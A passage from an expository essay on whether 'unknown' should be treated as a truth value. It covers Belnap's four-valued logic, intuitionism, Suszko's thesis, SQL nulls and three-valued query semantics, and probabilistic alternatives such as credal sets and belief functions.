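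The list of possibilities left open by ignorance differs from the supervaluationist's list in what it contains. Ciucci and colleagues compare the people who have bought a lottery ticket with the people who may hold the winning one. The two lists could have the same names, but everyone on the first has bought a ticket, whereas only one person on the second is the winner. The possibilities left open by ignorance are like the second list, because exactly one of them is how things are. For the supervaluationist, no member of the list has that status.

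An onlooker who doesn't know how the penny landed can still accept bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false, but a supervaluationist about tomorrow's sea battle gives it up. The calculation is the same in both cases, so it can't settle whether a statement has an unknown truth value or none at all.

### A computer that hears from several people

The American logician Nuel Belnap developed the best-known logic of this kind in the 1970s, for a computer that answers questions using information from several people. They are generally reliable but may contradict one another. Kapsner and Rivieccio (2023), in *The Value of the One Value*, describe how the computer keeps track of each basic statement with one of four values:

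- **True:** somebody has entered it as true and nobody has entered it as false.
- **False:** somebody has entered it as false and nobody has entered it as true.
- **Both:** it has been entered as true and as false.
- **Neither:** nobody has entered anything about it.

For longer sentences, the computer works out separately whether there is a "true" entry and whether there is a "false" one. "A or B" counts as told true if either part does, and as told false only if both parts do. "A and B" counts as told true only if both parts do, and as told false if either does. "Not" swaps told true and told false. The tables reduce to those of strong Kleene logic if no statement has both entries, and to those of the Logic of Paradox if every statement has at least one.

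The four values have two natural orders. In the truth order, "false" is lowest, "true" is highest and the other two lie between them. The information order ranks the values by how much has been reported, so "neither" is lowest and "both" is highest, even if conflicting reports are less useful than none.

These rules can give strange results. Suppose the computer has heard nothing about A and has conflicting reports about B. "A or B" counts as told true, because B has been reported true, but not as told false, because that would require a report that A is false. So it gets the plain value "true", although nobody would want to rely on either half. Kapsner and Rivieccio acknowledge this problem, which Belnap and his collaborator Alan Anderson had pointed out themselves.

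Belnap counted "both" as good enough to assert, along with "true", which stops a single contradiction in the database from implying everything. Kapsner and Rivieccio argue that only "true" is good enough. If a navigation system reports that turning left is correct and also that it is wrong, a sensible driver wouldn't turn left on that basis. The drawback of their choice is that "p and not p" can never be good enough to assert, so every conclusion follows from it.

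*On Ignorance and Contradiction Considered as Truth-Values* applied Dubois's objection to Belnap's system, where the proof about "U or U" also holds for "neither". The value "both" has a similar problem. Suppose Anne enters that the penny shows heads and Ben enters that it doesn't. Belnap's table gives "The penny shows heads and it does not" the value "both", so the computer treats the sentence as having some support, even though Anne and Ben would each reject it.

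Ciucci and Dubois (2019), in *A capacity-based framework encompassing Belnap–Dunn logic for reasoning about multisource information*, instead keep a separate list of possibilities for each source. A sentence has support if it is true in every possibility on at least one source's list. "The penny shows heads" and its negation each have support, so they are in conflict. The contradiction that joins them with "and" has no support, but its negation does, so the contradiction is rejected. Sources can also report how facts are linked, such as that two coins match. Belnap's computer can't store such reports because it takes entries only for basic statements.

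Their method is more cautious in another respect. If Anne reports only that it is raining in Amsterdam and Ben only that it is raining in Berlin, no single source supports "It is raining in Amsterdam and in Berlin". Belnap's table still gives that sentence the value "true", and Kapsner and Rivieccio think this is justified. Most people would want this result when combining reports that don't conflict.

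Wansing and Belnap (2010) replied to Dubois's critique in *Generalized truth values*, and Dubois (2010) answered them in the same issue with *Author's response to Wansing and Belnap's Generalized truth-values*. Belnap had never taken his four values for kinds of truth. Kapsner and Rivieccio point out that he called them "epistemic" and contrasted them with "ontological" truth. Wansing, in *Remarks on Semantic Information and Logic*, also treats them as records of what somebody has been told, and suggests that we can think of logic as the study of how information flows. Shramko and Wansing, in *Supplement to Truth Values*, extend the idea to computers that pass such records to one another. The number of values reaches 65,536 after only a few steps, but the resulting logic stays the same.

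This is a better reply to the charge of confusion than to the proof. A computer that has received no information about p has also received none about "p or not p", so "neither" correctly records its input. But Belnap wanted a computer that also answers questions by deduction. If every source takes p to be either true or false, the right answer to "p or not p?" is "yes", even if no one has entered anything about p.

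### Undecided questions without a third value

Intuitionistic logic also gives up excluded middle, but without adding a truth value. It grew out of the view that a mathematical statement is true only if there is a proof of it. An intuitionist can assert "A or B" only if they can establish A or establish B, and can assert "not A" only if they can show that A leads to a contradiction.

A search could prove the sentence "Somewhere in the decimal digits of π there are a million sevens in a row" by finding such a run, but no search could refute it, because there are always more digits to check. Until someone has a proof, a refutation, or a method sure to produce one or the other, an intuitionist won't assert that such a run either exists or doesn't.

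Declining to assert "p or not p" does not put the sentence in a third category. Intuitionistic logic proves that "p or not p" can't be false. Suppose it were false. Then p could not be true, since that would make "p or not p" true. But this establishes "not p", which also makes "p or not p" true and contradicts the supposition. So the intuitionist denies that excluded middle has exceptions, but still declines to assert that it holds for every sentence.

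Wansing describes Andrzej Grzegorczyk and Saul Kripke's way of picturing this as a set of information states that can grow into richer ones. "A or B" holds in a state if A or B already holds there. "If A then B" holds if B holds whenever A does, in that state and in every richer one. "Not A" holds if A holds in no richer state. So "If there is such a run, there is such a run" holds today, while "If there is such a run, it will rain tomorrow" need not, even though all their parts are undecided. A truth table must give these two conditionals the same value if all their parts have the same value. The information states can distinguish them because they include what might be found out later.

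In 1932 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no finite truth table captures intuitionistic logic, whatever its values mean. Suppose somebody offers a table with three values that makes exactly the intuitionistic laws come out as laws. Take four unrelated basic sentences, p, q, r and s, and form a long "or" sentence stating that at least two of them are equivalent:

(p if and only if q), or (p if and only if r), or (p if and only if s), or (q if and only if r), or (q if and only if s), or (r if and only if s).

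With four sentences and only three values, at least two of the sentences must share a value. If p and q do, replacing q with p doesn't change the value of the long sentence, but one of its parts becomes "p if and only if p", which is a law. An "or" sentence with a law as one of its parts is also a law, so the table must give the new sentence, and therefore the original, a value good enough to assert. The same happens however we assign the values, so the long sentence is a law according to the table.

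Given any four sentences, a three-valued table must assign two of them the same value, so it counts as a law the "or" sentence saying that some pair of them is equivalent. In intuitionistic logic, an "or" sentence is a law only if one of its parts is, and no law makes two unrelated sentences equivalent, so the table is wrong. A table with a hundred values fails in the same way with a hundred and one sentences. Adding "unknown" to true and false to represent the intuitionist's undecided questions therefore produces a different logic.

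### Suszko's two values

The Polish logician Roman Suszko thought that many-valued logics have only two logical values. Schang (2020), in *A Judgmental Reconstruction of Some of Professor Woleński's Logical and Philosophical Writings*, quotes his remark that "any multiplication of logical values is a mad idea". Suszko distinguished logical values, which determine what follows from what, from the values in a truth table, which he called algebraic. A table can have more than two algebraic values, but each is either designated (good enough to assert) or not, so there are only two logical values.

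Suszko's thesis is that two logical values are enough to describe any logic that meets some standard conditions. One condition is that a valid argument stays valid when we replace its basic sentences with others throughout. In strong Kleene logic, for example, we can label each sentence in a truth-table row "yes" if its value is 1 and "no" if its value is ½ or 0. An argument is valid in Kleene's logic exactly when no row has "yes" for all the premises and "no" for the conclusion. The two labels therefore give the same valid arguments as the three values. Marcos's *The Value of the Two Values* restates two variants of Belnap's four-valued logic in this way.

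But the new labels aren't truth-functional, because the label of p doesn't determine the label of "not p". If p has the value 0, then p gets "no" and "not p" gets "yes", but if p has the value ½, both get "no". So to calculate the labels, we still need the third value or something that makes the same distinction.

Suszko's thesis doesn't support bivalence either. Bivalence is the claim that every proposition is true or false, whereas "no" means only "not good enough to assert", which covers both false and unknown sentences. An open-future theorist and a defender of bivalence could both accept the thesis. Schang accepts that two values are enough to define what follows from what, but defends the algebraic values because they can explain, for example, how a sceptic who rejects both a claim and its denial differs from somebody who accepts one of them.

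### Where the tables can be trusted

The objection to truth tables is weakest where the third value describes a process rather than somebody's knowledge. *Truth versus Information in Logic Programming* (Naish and Søndergaard, 2013) discusses a program containing a rule that amounts to "b has the property if b has the property". A computer checking whether b has the property will loop forever. If it evaluates "b has the property or b does not" by running each half, it won't get an answer to that either, so "undefined or undefined" is undefined here, as in Kleene's table.

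The tables are still a reliable approximation of what a person knows. In strong Kleene logic, finding out the values of the unknown parts never overturns a value of 1 or 0. Each possibility on a person's list fills in those parts, so a sentence with the value 1 is true in every possibility, and one with the value 0 is false in every possibility. The tables are wrong only when they give ½ to a sentence that has the same value, 1 or 0, in every possibility.

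Ciucci and colleagues identify a large class of cases in which even these mistakes don't occur. In these cases, the sentence is built from basic sentences using only "and" and "or", and the list of possibilities includes one in which all the unsettled basic sentences are true and another in which they are all false. The matching coins meet both conditions, so the tables correctly give "Both coins show heads" ½. If the onlooker had announced that the coins differ, the second condition would fail. "The penny or the dime shows heads" would then be certain, but the tables would still give it ½.

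The tables also take little computation. A computer needs one look-up for each connective, so a sentence with 50 connectives takes 50 look-ups, however many of its parts are unknown. Checking the possible combinations of truth values one by one is much slower, because each additional unknown sentence can double the number of combinations, and thirty unknown sentences allow more than a billion. A program can therefore use the tables first, accept any 1 or 0 they give, and run the longer check only on sentences that come out as ½.

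## What databases gained and lost with "unknown"

A relational database stores information in tables, and programmers retrieve it with a language called SQL. A missing entry is marked with a null. Comparing a null with anything gives "unknown", which SQL combines with "true" and "false" using the strong Kleene tables. *Do We Need Many-valued Logics for Incomplete Information?* (Console, Guagliardo and Libkin, 2019) says that every relational database system uses this logic, which makes SQL the largest practical trial of an unknown value.

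In 1975 Edgar Codd, who devised the relational model, proposed using Kleene's three-valued logic to handle missing values in databases. He later considered a four-valued logic but argued that the extra value was not worth the added complexity. The SQL standard adopted the three-valued version.

### One missing entry

A club keeps a table of its members, and nobody has filled in Ben's town.

| Name | Town |
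|---|---|
| Ana | Leeds |
| Ben | null |
| Cara | York |

The secretary wants to write to everyone who lives outside Leeds, and runs this query:

`SELECT name FROM members WHERE town <> 'Leeds'`

The symbol `<>` means "is not equal to", and the database checks the condition after `WHERE` for each row. The secretary expects everyone except the Leeds members but gets only Cara. The table shows how this query and several related ones exclude Ben.

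| Condition | Ana | Ben | Cara | Names returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `town = 'Leeds'` | true | unknown | false | Ana |
| `town <> 'Leeds'` | false | unknown | true | Cara |
| `NOT (town = 'Leeds')` | false | unknown | true | Cara |
| `town = 'Leeds' OR town <> 'Leeds'` | true | unknown | true | Ana, Cara |
| `town IS NULL` | false | true | false | Ben |

The database evaluates conditions with three values but returns only the rows for which the whole condition is true. It therefore treats "unknown" as "false", but only after evaluating the whole condition. If it had changed Ben's "unknown" to "false" before applying `NOT`, he would have appeared on the third list.

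Leaving Ben off the list of people outside Leeds is cautious, since he may live in Leeds. But leaving him off the fourth list is a mistake if he lives anywhere. This happens because the Kleene tables make "p or not p" unknown whenever p is unknown, even though "p or not p" is certain to be true.

Libkin and Peterfreund (2023) point out in *SQL Nulls and Two-Valued Logic* that SQL doesn't always treat "unknown" as "false". A database can enforce rules on its contents, for example that every customer number in the orders table must also appear in the customers table. SQL counts such a rule as satisfied unless it is false, so here "unknown" has the same effect as "true". When SQL groups rows, it puts all the nulls together as if they were equal, although comparing two nulls gives "unknown".

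### Who has not paid?

Suppose the club also has a table of payments with two rows. One has Cara's name on it and the other has a null. The secretary can look for members who haven't paid in two ways that many programmers take to be equivalent:

- `SELECT name FROM members WHERE name NOT IN (SELECT payer FROM payments)`
- `SELECT name FROM members WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT * FROM payments WHERE payer = name)`

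The `NOT IN` query returns nobody. For Ana, the database evaluates "not (Ana is Cara or Ana is null)". The first comparison is false and the second is unknown, so the "or" is unknown and so is its negation. The result is also unknown for Ben, and it is false for Cara. When the list of payers contains a null, the condition cannot be true for any member.

The `NOT EXISTS` query returns Ana and Ben. For Ana, the inner query searches for payments with her name. Comparing her name with the null gives unknown, so the inner query discards that row and finds nothing. `EXISTS` is therefore false, and `NOT EXISTS` is true. But the payment without a name may be Ana's, in which case the list is wrong to include her.

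Many users would still rather have the longer list. Toussaint, Guagliardo and colleagues (2022), in *Troubles with Nulls, Views from the Users*, showed database users small tables and queries and asked them to build the answers they wanted. For a `NOT IN` query, 84.5% wanted more rows than SQL returns. For `NOT EXISTS`, 78.3% wanted exactly what SQL returns. Between 42% and 49% disagreed with how SQL handles "not equal" between a null and an ordinary value, the comparison that left Ben out, but only 3% to 5% disagreed with how it handles "equal". These percentages are a rough guide, because the 175 participants, about three quarters of them practitioners, came through mailing lists and online forums, and only 94 finished.

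One reason to want Ana on the list is that a null need not stand for an unknown name. The payment might be bank interest, which has no payer. Respondents could choose several meanings for a null. Over 85% said it can mean that no value exists or that the field doesn't apply, over 60% that nothing is known about the value, and nearly 40% that a value exists but is unknown. The meanings they chose may not explain their preferences, though, because Toussaint and colleagues could not predict from those meanings which answers people wanted.

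### The case for going back to two values

The database writers Chris Date and Hugh Darwen have long argued that SQL should have no nulls. In the lecture *How To Handle Missing Information Without Using NULL*, Darwen (2012) objected that there is only one null, while an entry can be missing for many reasons. A standards committee had already listed 14 interpretations of null in 1975. Toussaint and colleagues quote Date's warning that "you can never trust the answers you get from a database with nulls". Another common complaint is that programmers think in two values and so misread their own queries.

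Date and Darwen proposed dropping nulls in 1995 and returning to two-valued logic. O'Reilly's *A Relational Approach to Missing Information*, an appendix to an SQL textbook, describes one such approach, which can still record many kinds of missing information. For the club, one table could list all members and another could give towns, with rows only for Ana and Cara. A third could list members whose town nobody knows, including Ben, and a fourth those with no fixed home. The statement "Ben is on the list of members whose town nobody knows" is then true, and no table has a blank entry.

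The secretary then has to decide whether "outside Leeds" means "with a recorded town other than Leeds" or "with no record of living in Leeds", and write the query accordingly. This makes the meaning clearer, but even simple questions may involve several tables. Some commercial systems have adopted designs without nulls, but most SQL databases contain nulls, as Libkin and Peterfreund note, so their users still need a way to handle them.

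### Answers that hold however the blanks are filled

Database theorists have a standard for judging answers when a null stands for a value that exists but is unknown. An answer is certain if it is correct whatever the missing values are. Imieliński and Lipski (1984) read nulls this way and wanted users to get answers that might be partial but would be correct. Only Ben hasn't paid if the unnamed payment is Ana's, only Ana hasn't if it is Ben's, and neither has paid if it is anyone else's. Neither name is a correct answer in all three cases, so there are no certain answers. By this standard, `NOT IN` is right here and `NOT EXISTS` is wrong.

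This amounts to checking a statement against a list of possibilities, and it is just as slow. Shortcuts exist for some kinds of query, but the general problem is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the tables grow.

*Approximations and Refinements of Certain Answers via Many-Valued Logics* (Console, Guagliardo and Libkin, 2016) describes a fast method that never wrongly calls an answer certain. It changes how the database evaluates the simplest statements. "Ana is among the payers" is true if her name is in the table, false if no row could become her name when the blanks are filled, and unknown otherwise. The method then combines these values using the Kleene tables, which never give a "true" or "false" that new information could overturn. "Ana has not paid" now comes out unknown, because a blank could stand for her name.

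The method can still miss answers that are certain, such as Ben on the list of people who live either in Leeds or elsewhere. But no other three-valued method that works through a query piece by piece and offers the same guarantee gives more information. The false accusation against Ana therefore came from SQL turning "unknown" into "false" inside the query before applying "not", rather than from Kleene's tables.

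### Six states of knowledge

Kleene's logic gives every unsettled statement the same value. In their 2019 paper, Console and colleagues worked out how many values a logic would have if each state of partial knowledge had its own. They start with a set of possible worlds, such as the different ways of filling in the blanks. A person may or may not know of a world in which a statement p is true, and may or may not know of one in which it is false, which makes four states. Knowing that p is true in every world, or false in every world, adds two more, for six in total.

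| Value | What the person knows about p |
|---|---|
| t | It is true in every world |
| f | It is false in every world |
| s | It is true in some worlds and false in others |
| st | It is true in at least one world, but perhaps in all |
| sf | It is false in at least one world, but perhaps in all |
| u | Nothing about whether it is ever true or ever false |

"The coin under the cup shows heads" has the value s for anyone who knows that both results are possible. A sentence in a sealed envelope has the value u, because it might be a logical law or a contradiction.

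The truth tables give each compound the value that describes what can be inferred from the values of its parts. Suppose p and q both have the value s. Then p is false in some world, so "p and q" is false there too. But there may be no world in which both are true, since q might be "not p". The tables therefore give "s and s" the value sf.

This causes trouble when q is p itself, because repeating a sentence loses information. If p has the value s, "p and p" gets sf. Similarly, "st and st" is u, because the two sentences might be true only in different worlds, and "sf or sf" is u, because they might be false only in different worlds.

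Database systems speed up queries by rewriting conditions, and for this they need "and" and "or" to be idempotent and distributive. Idempotence means that "a and a" and "a or a" always have the same value as a, so the system can delete repetitions. Distributivity means that "a and (b or c)" always has the same value as "(a and b) or (a and c)", and likewise with "and" and "or" exchanged. Console and colleagues prove that Kleene's logic is the largest part of the six-valued logic that contains t and has both properties. No larger part has both because, as the examples above show, s, st and sf each break idempotence, which leaves t, f and u.

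They conclude that SQL's designers chose the right three-valued logic. The theorem supports that choice on engineering grounds, though, because its conditions come from what query systems need. The drawback is that the coin, whose proper value is s, must be given the same value, u, as the sentence in the envelope.

### No new questions

To express statements like "Some payment is Ana's", SQL needs predicate logic, which adds "for some" and "for every" to "and", "or" and "not". Console and colleagues prove that once a logic has these, extra truth values don't let it express anything new. For any formula in a many-valued predicate logic, and for each truth value, there is an ordinary two-valued formula that is true exactly when the original has that value.

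The condition `town = 'Leeds'` shows how the translation works. It is true when the town is Leeds, false when the town is not null and not Leeds, and unknown when the town is null. Each of these descriptions is either true or false of any row. We can then translate longer conditions using their parts. For example, "A or B" is unknown when neither part is true and at least one is unknown.

The theorem has two conditions. One is that the simplest statements already have two-valued translations, as they do under SQL's rules and under the corrected rule for "Ana is among the payers". The other is weak idempotence, which means that combining three copies of a value with "and" or with "or" gives the same result as combining two. The six-valued logic isn't idempotent, since "s and s" is sf, but it meets this condition. For example, "s and s and s" is also sf.

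Weak idempotence matters because "Some payment is Ana's" amounts to a long "or" with one part for each payment. With weak idempotence, the result depends only on whether each truth value occurs never, once or at least twice, which two-valued logic can express. Without it, the result could depend on whether the number of payments is odd or even, which two-valued predicate logic cannot express in general.

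Console and colleagues compare three logics for SQL: a two-valued one that treats null as an ordinary value, equal only to itself; the textbook three-valued logic; and a version of it with an extra operation that turns "unknown" into "false", as `WHERE` does. Any formula in one has a counterpart in each of the others that is true in exactly the same cases. The comparison considers only when formulas are true because SQL returns only the rows for which the query's condition is true.

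Although the two logics are equally powerful, the translated queries may run more slowly on existing systems, which build on forty years of work on speeding up three-valued queries. For that reason, Console and colleagues do not recommend that databases abandon three values, though they consider two-valued logic an option for new languages.

### Why two-valued evaluation still goes wrong

A theorem in the 2016 paper by Console and colleagues seems to support the opposite conclusion. If a database gives every statement the value true or false and follows the classical tables for "and", "or" and "not", it will sometimes return answers that aren't certain. The proof needs only one member, Ana, and one payment with no name on it.

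1. "Ana is a member" has to be true. If it were false, "Ana is not a member" would be true, which is wrong.
2. "Ana has paid" has to be false, because the payment may be someone else's and so it isn't certain that she has paid.
3. "Ana has not paid" is then true, by the table for "not".
4. "Ana is a member and has not paid" is therefore true, by the table for "and". But the payment may be hers, so this isn't certain.

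The two theorems are compatible because one is about which questions two-valued logic can express, and the other is about evaluating a question exactly as written. The secretary can get a safe answer from a two-valued database with a query that lists a member only if no payment has that member's name and every payment has a name. This condition is false for Ana, so she stays off the list. Unlike the original query, the new one explicitly checks for missing names.

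As in minimal epistemic logic, two separate conditions replace "unknown". Here, "It is certain that Ana has paid" and "It is certain that Ana has not paid" are both false.

### SQL without the third value

Libkin and Peterfreund propose a two-valued SQL that keeps nulls, a combination that the query language of Ingres, an early database system, already used in the 1970s. In their version, any comparison with a null is immediately false, whereas standard SQL treats it as unknown until the whole condition has been evaluated. In a variant, two nulls count as equal. Libkin and Peterfreund prove that their version can express exactly the same queries as the core of standard SQL, including totals, averages and recursion. A program can translate its queries into standard SQL with only a proportionate increase in length, so existing databases could run them. The result also holds for other many-valued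 logics, as long as the order and grouping of terms joined by "and" or by "or" don't matter and SQL can express the conditions under which each comparison gets each value.

Of 121 queries in two standard benchmarks, 120 meet a condition that guarantees the same results under two-valued and three-valued logic. Experienced programmers wrote those queries and knew how to avoid trouble with nulls, so everyday code might be affected more often. Libkin and Peterfreund also surveyed 57 people, mostly practitioners. Where the results differed, respondents preferred the two-valued ones by about three to one on average. They favoured two values by a smaller margin, 60% to 40%, when asked which pairs of queries should be equivalent.

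Wang and colleagues (2023), in *No More Nulls!*, go further and remove nulls from SQL's semantics altogether. They represent a missing entry by leaving out a row, much as Date and Darwen wanted, and their version is also as expressive as the three-valued version.

Under Libkin and Peterfreund's rules, `NOT IN` and `NOT EXISTS` return the same list of people who haven't paid, which includes Ana and Ben. Ben also appears when the secretary searches for `NOT (town = 'Leeds')`, but still not for `town <> 'Leeds'`, because comparing his missing town directly with either `=` or `<>` gives false. Libkin and Peterfreund treat certainty as a separate problem, to be solved by changing how databases evaluate queries once the logic is easier to use. Until then, the secretary gets a list that most respondents would prefer, but it doesn't show that Ana may have paid.

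## Probability as the alternative to a third value

The club secretary could have written a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, beside Ana's name. Someone who keeps to two truth values can say that Ana either has paid or hasn't, and that the secretary's uncertainty should be expressed as a credence. A credence of 0.9 that Ana has paid calls for a different letter from a credence of 0.1, but a secretary using a third value would mark both cases "unknown".

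### Weights on possibilities

To calculate with credences, we can list the ways things could be and give each one a weight, so that the weights add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the possibilities in which it is true. If p is "The coin shows heads" and has a probability of 0.5, then "not p" also has a probability of 0.5. Exactly one of them is true in each possibility, so the probability of "p or not p" is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and that of "p and not p" is 0. The strong Kleene tables give both of these compound sentences the value ½ when p has the value ½.

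Probability avoids the problem with truth tables because it isn't truth-functional either. Suppose a penny and a dime each have a probability of 0.5 of showing heads. The probability that both do is 0.25 if the tosses are independent, 0.5 if the coins are certain to match and 0 if they are certain to differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the general limits, writing P for probability:

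- P(p and q) is at least P(p) + P(q) − 1, or 0 if that is negative, and at most the smaller of P(p) and P(q).
- P(p or q) is at least the larger of P(p) and P(q), and at most P(p) + P(q), or 1 if that sum is greater.

If p has a probability of 0.7 and q has 0.6, the probability of "p and q" can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, and that of "p or q" anywhere from 0.7 to 1. Kleene's min and max rules give 0.6 and 0.7, which are correct only if p and q are true together as often as possible. The rules therefore give the wrong probabilities for p and "not p", which are never true together.

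The drawback of probability is that we need a weight for every combination of truth values, rather than one number per sentence, unless we can assume that many of the sentences are independent.

Someone who learns that E is true drops the possibilities in which E is false and scales up the others until they add up to 1 again. This rule, conditionalisation, makes the new credence in X equal to P(X and E) divided by P(E). Suppose both coins are fair and independent, and an onlooker reports that at least one shows heads. Three of the four equally likely outcomes remain, and the penny shows heads in two of them, so the credence that it does rises from 1/2 to 2/3. With a third value, "The penny shows heads" would be unknown before the report and unknown after it. (Bruno de Finetti's three-valued conditional fits this rule, since it also sets aside the cases in which the "if" part is false.)

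### Even odds and no idea

Suppose you have seen a hundred tosses of one coin, and about half landed heads. A second coin may be bent, and you have never seen it tossed. Nothing you know favours heads over tails for the second coin, so your credence in heads on the next toss will presumably be 0.5 for both, even though you know a lot about the first coin and almost nothing about the second. In *Uncertainty Theories, Degrees of Truth and Epistemic States*, Dubois objects to using a single probability for every state of information because equal probabilities cannot distinguish pure randomness from lack of knowledge.

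Kleene's third value doesn't distinguish the two coins either, because nobody knows how either will land and both sentences get ½. The objection is a reason to want something richer than a single number, but not to go back to "unknown".

In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from what he called the weight of the argument, which is the quantity of relevant evidence. Peden's *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* explains that new evidence can raise or lower the probability, but either way it adds to the weight. The two coins have the same probability of heads but different amounts of evidence behind it.

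A defender of single probabilities can reply that the difference appears when new evidence arrives. If you start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, your credence in heads after seeing h heads in n tosses should be (h + 1)/(n + 2). For the coin you have never seen tossed, that is 1/2, and a single head raises it to 2/3. For a coin that has landed heads 50 times in 100, it is 51/102, also 1/2, but another head raises it only to 52/103, or about 0.505. The second credence is more resilient. A person's full set of credences therefore reflects how much evidence they have, although the 0.5 alone does not.

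Resilience is a good way to represent the difference using probability, but it doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the familiar coin. In an example from the economist Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The first preference suggests that they think red is more likely than blue. The second suggests that they think blue is more likely than red, because yellow wins in both of those bets. No single set of probabilities fits both choices if people prefer the bet with the better chance of winning.

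Scholars disagree about whether this pattern is reasonable, and some experiments suggest that it is less common than once thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Al-Najjar and Weinstein trace it to habits suited to situations in which somebody can rig the odds. Outside the laboratory, a stranger who offers a bet may well know more about the odds than the person deciding whether to take it.

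Another difficulty is that someone who doesn't know whether a claim is true may have no natural probability to assign to it. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? No number is a natural choice here, as 0.5 is for an untested coin because it has two sides. A rule that treats all possibilities alike gives different answers depending on how one divides them up.

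### Sets of probabilities

Some philosophers and statisticians therefore represent a person's opinion by a set of probability functions. We can picture the set as a committee whose members each have precise credences. All members give heads a probability of 0.5 for the familiar coin. For the coin you know nothing about, every number from 0 to 1 is some member's probability for heads. Each member follows the ordinary rules of probability, so all of them give "heads or not heads" a probability of 1.

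In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of red is 1/3 under every member, while the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3. The table shows the expected payment under different members for bets that pay $90 if won.

| The bet wins if the marble is | Lowest expected payment | Highest expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| red | $30 | $30 |
| blue | $0 | $60 |
| blue or yellow | $60 | $60 |
| red or yellow | $30 | $90 |

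Someone who judges each bet by its lowest expected payment will choose red over blue and "blue or yellow" over "red or yellow", as many people do. The probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but these ranges alone don't show that the two add up to exactly 2/3 in every committee member's opinion, which only the members' individual opinions show.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against treating the width of a probability range as a measure of ignorance. It gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses, one of whom says that a coin favours heads while the other says that it favours tails. Their reports are evidence, but they might still justify a wide range.

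New information can also make a range wider. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias, then tells you only whether they match. If they match, the fair coin shows heads exactly when the other coin does. A committee member who gave the unknown coin a 0.9 chance of heads now gives the fair coin 0.9 too, and a member who said 0.2 now says 0.2. Your opinion about the fair coin has widened from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The same happens if the coins differ, so you know in advance that either answer will leave you less definite. Specialists call this dilation. Some treat it as a refutation of the approach, while others reply that you have learned that the fair coin's result is linked to that of a coin whose bias you don't know.

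Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people always have precise credences. His argument uses two bets, offered one after the other. With the coin of unknown bias, one bet could win $15 on heads and lose $10 on tails, and the other could win $15 on tails and lose $10 on heads. Taking both guarantees $5. Anyone with a precise credence in heads will accept at least one, because the first is worth taking at 0.4 or above and the second at 0.6 or below. But for each bet, some committee members expect a loss, so a person who accepts only bets that every member approves will turn down both and miss the guaranteed $5. Defenders of sets can answer that someone who knows both bets are coming should judge them together. They then have to explain why having accepted or refused the first bet should affect the choice about the second.

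### Belief functions

The mathematicians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed another approach, which leaves part of the total weight unassigned when the evidence doesn't determine where it should go. Dubois illustrates it with an unreliable witness. Suppose the witness says that a coin of unknown bias shows heads. You think there is a 30% chance that the witness never looked and is making it up, and a 10% chance that the witness is lying if they did look.

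- The report is honest and informed with a chance of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. This weight goes to heads.
- The onlooker looked and is lying with a chance of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. This weight goes to tails.
- The onlooker never looked with a chance of 0.30. The report is then useless, so this weight goes to "heads or tails".

The degree of certainty in heads is 0.63, the weight that definitely supports it. Its plausibility is 0.63 + 0.30 = 0.93, the weight that does not count against it. The gap of 0.30 measures how much the evidence leaves open. With no evidence, certainty would be 0 and plausibility 1. For a coin known to be fair, both would be 0.5. "Heads or tails" has a certainty of 1 in all three cases, although in the first case the separate certainties of heads and tails add up to only 0.70.

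Someone who knew that the coin was fair, and that a bluffing onlooker would name either side equally often, could split the remaining 0.30 evenly and get an ordinary probability of 0.78. A belief function leaves the 0.30 unsplit when there are no grounds for splitting it. This is closer than a single probability to what people seem to want from "unknown", but the uncommitted part describes the evidence, and the coin itself still shows either heads or tails.

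### Statements that are only roughly true

As described above, sets of probabilities and belief functions still assume that each proposition is either true or false. The AI researcher Richard Ngo rejects this assumption in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Bayesianism here means the view that ideal reasoners assign credences to true-or-false propositions and update those credences by conditionalisation. Ngo objects that many useful statements are true only to some extent. "There is a grocery store 500 metres from my house" may be true as an approximation but false if the distance is meant to be exact to the centimetre.

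Reasoning from a nearly true statement can lead to a false conclusion. "The Earth is a sphere" is close to the truth, and every point on a sphere's surface is by definition the same distance from its centre. It seems to follow that the Earth has no mountains. Ngo concludes that we should assess whole models of the world by how close they come to the truth. Newton's mechanics, for example, is not fully true, but it is closer to the truth than Aristotle's.

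John Wentworth replied in the comments that the statement about the store leaves open how large an error the speaker allows, and that this error is a distance in metres, not a degree of truth. More generally, a listener who is uncertain which precise claim a speaker means can assign a probability to each possibility. This also works for "sphere". The statement about the Earth is true only if the word means "roughly round", and the one about equal distances is true only if it means a perfect sphere, so no single meaning makes both premises true.

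Ngo answered with the example of the prediction "Humanity will be extinct in 100 years". The speaker may never have considered whether this would come true if people's descendants had engineered themselves into another species. If so, there is no fact about which precise claim they meant. Wentworth responded that a Bayesian can remain uncertain about a meaning even after learning every physical fact. Ngo regards that as confusing vagueness with uncertainty, and seems right, because it is hard to say what the remaining uncertainty would be about. Another commenter recommended asking people to be more precise. That settles most practical cases, though the new wording will usually be somewhat vague too.

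A separate reply to Ngo's emphasis on models was that scientists state their models in propositions, such as equations. Ngo accepts propositions about what a model contains, but not as the way to describe how well the model fits the world. Ngo has since called most formal accounts of in-between truth values "pretty useless" and said that the point about models was the main one.

None of this supports "unknown" as a truth value, because a statement can be only roughly true even when no information is missing, as when a person of borderline height is called "tall". Vagueness does limit which questions are suitable for testing people's confidence, because a respondent who knows all the relevant facts may still hesitate between "true" and "false" on a vague question.

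### Is suspended judgement a middling credence?

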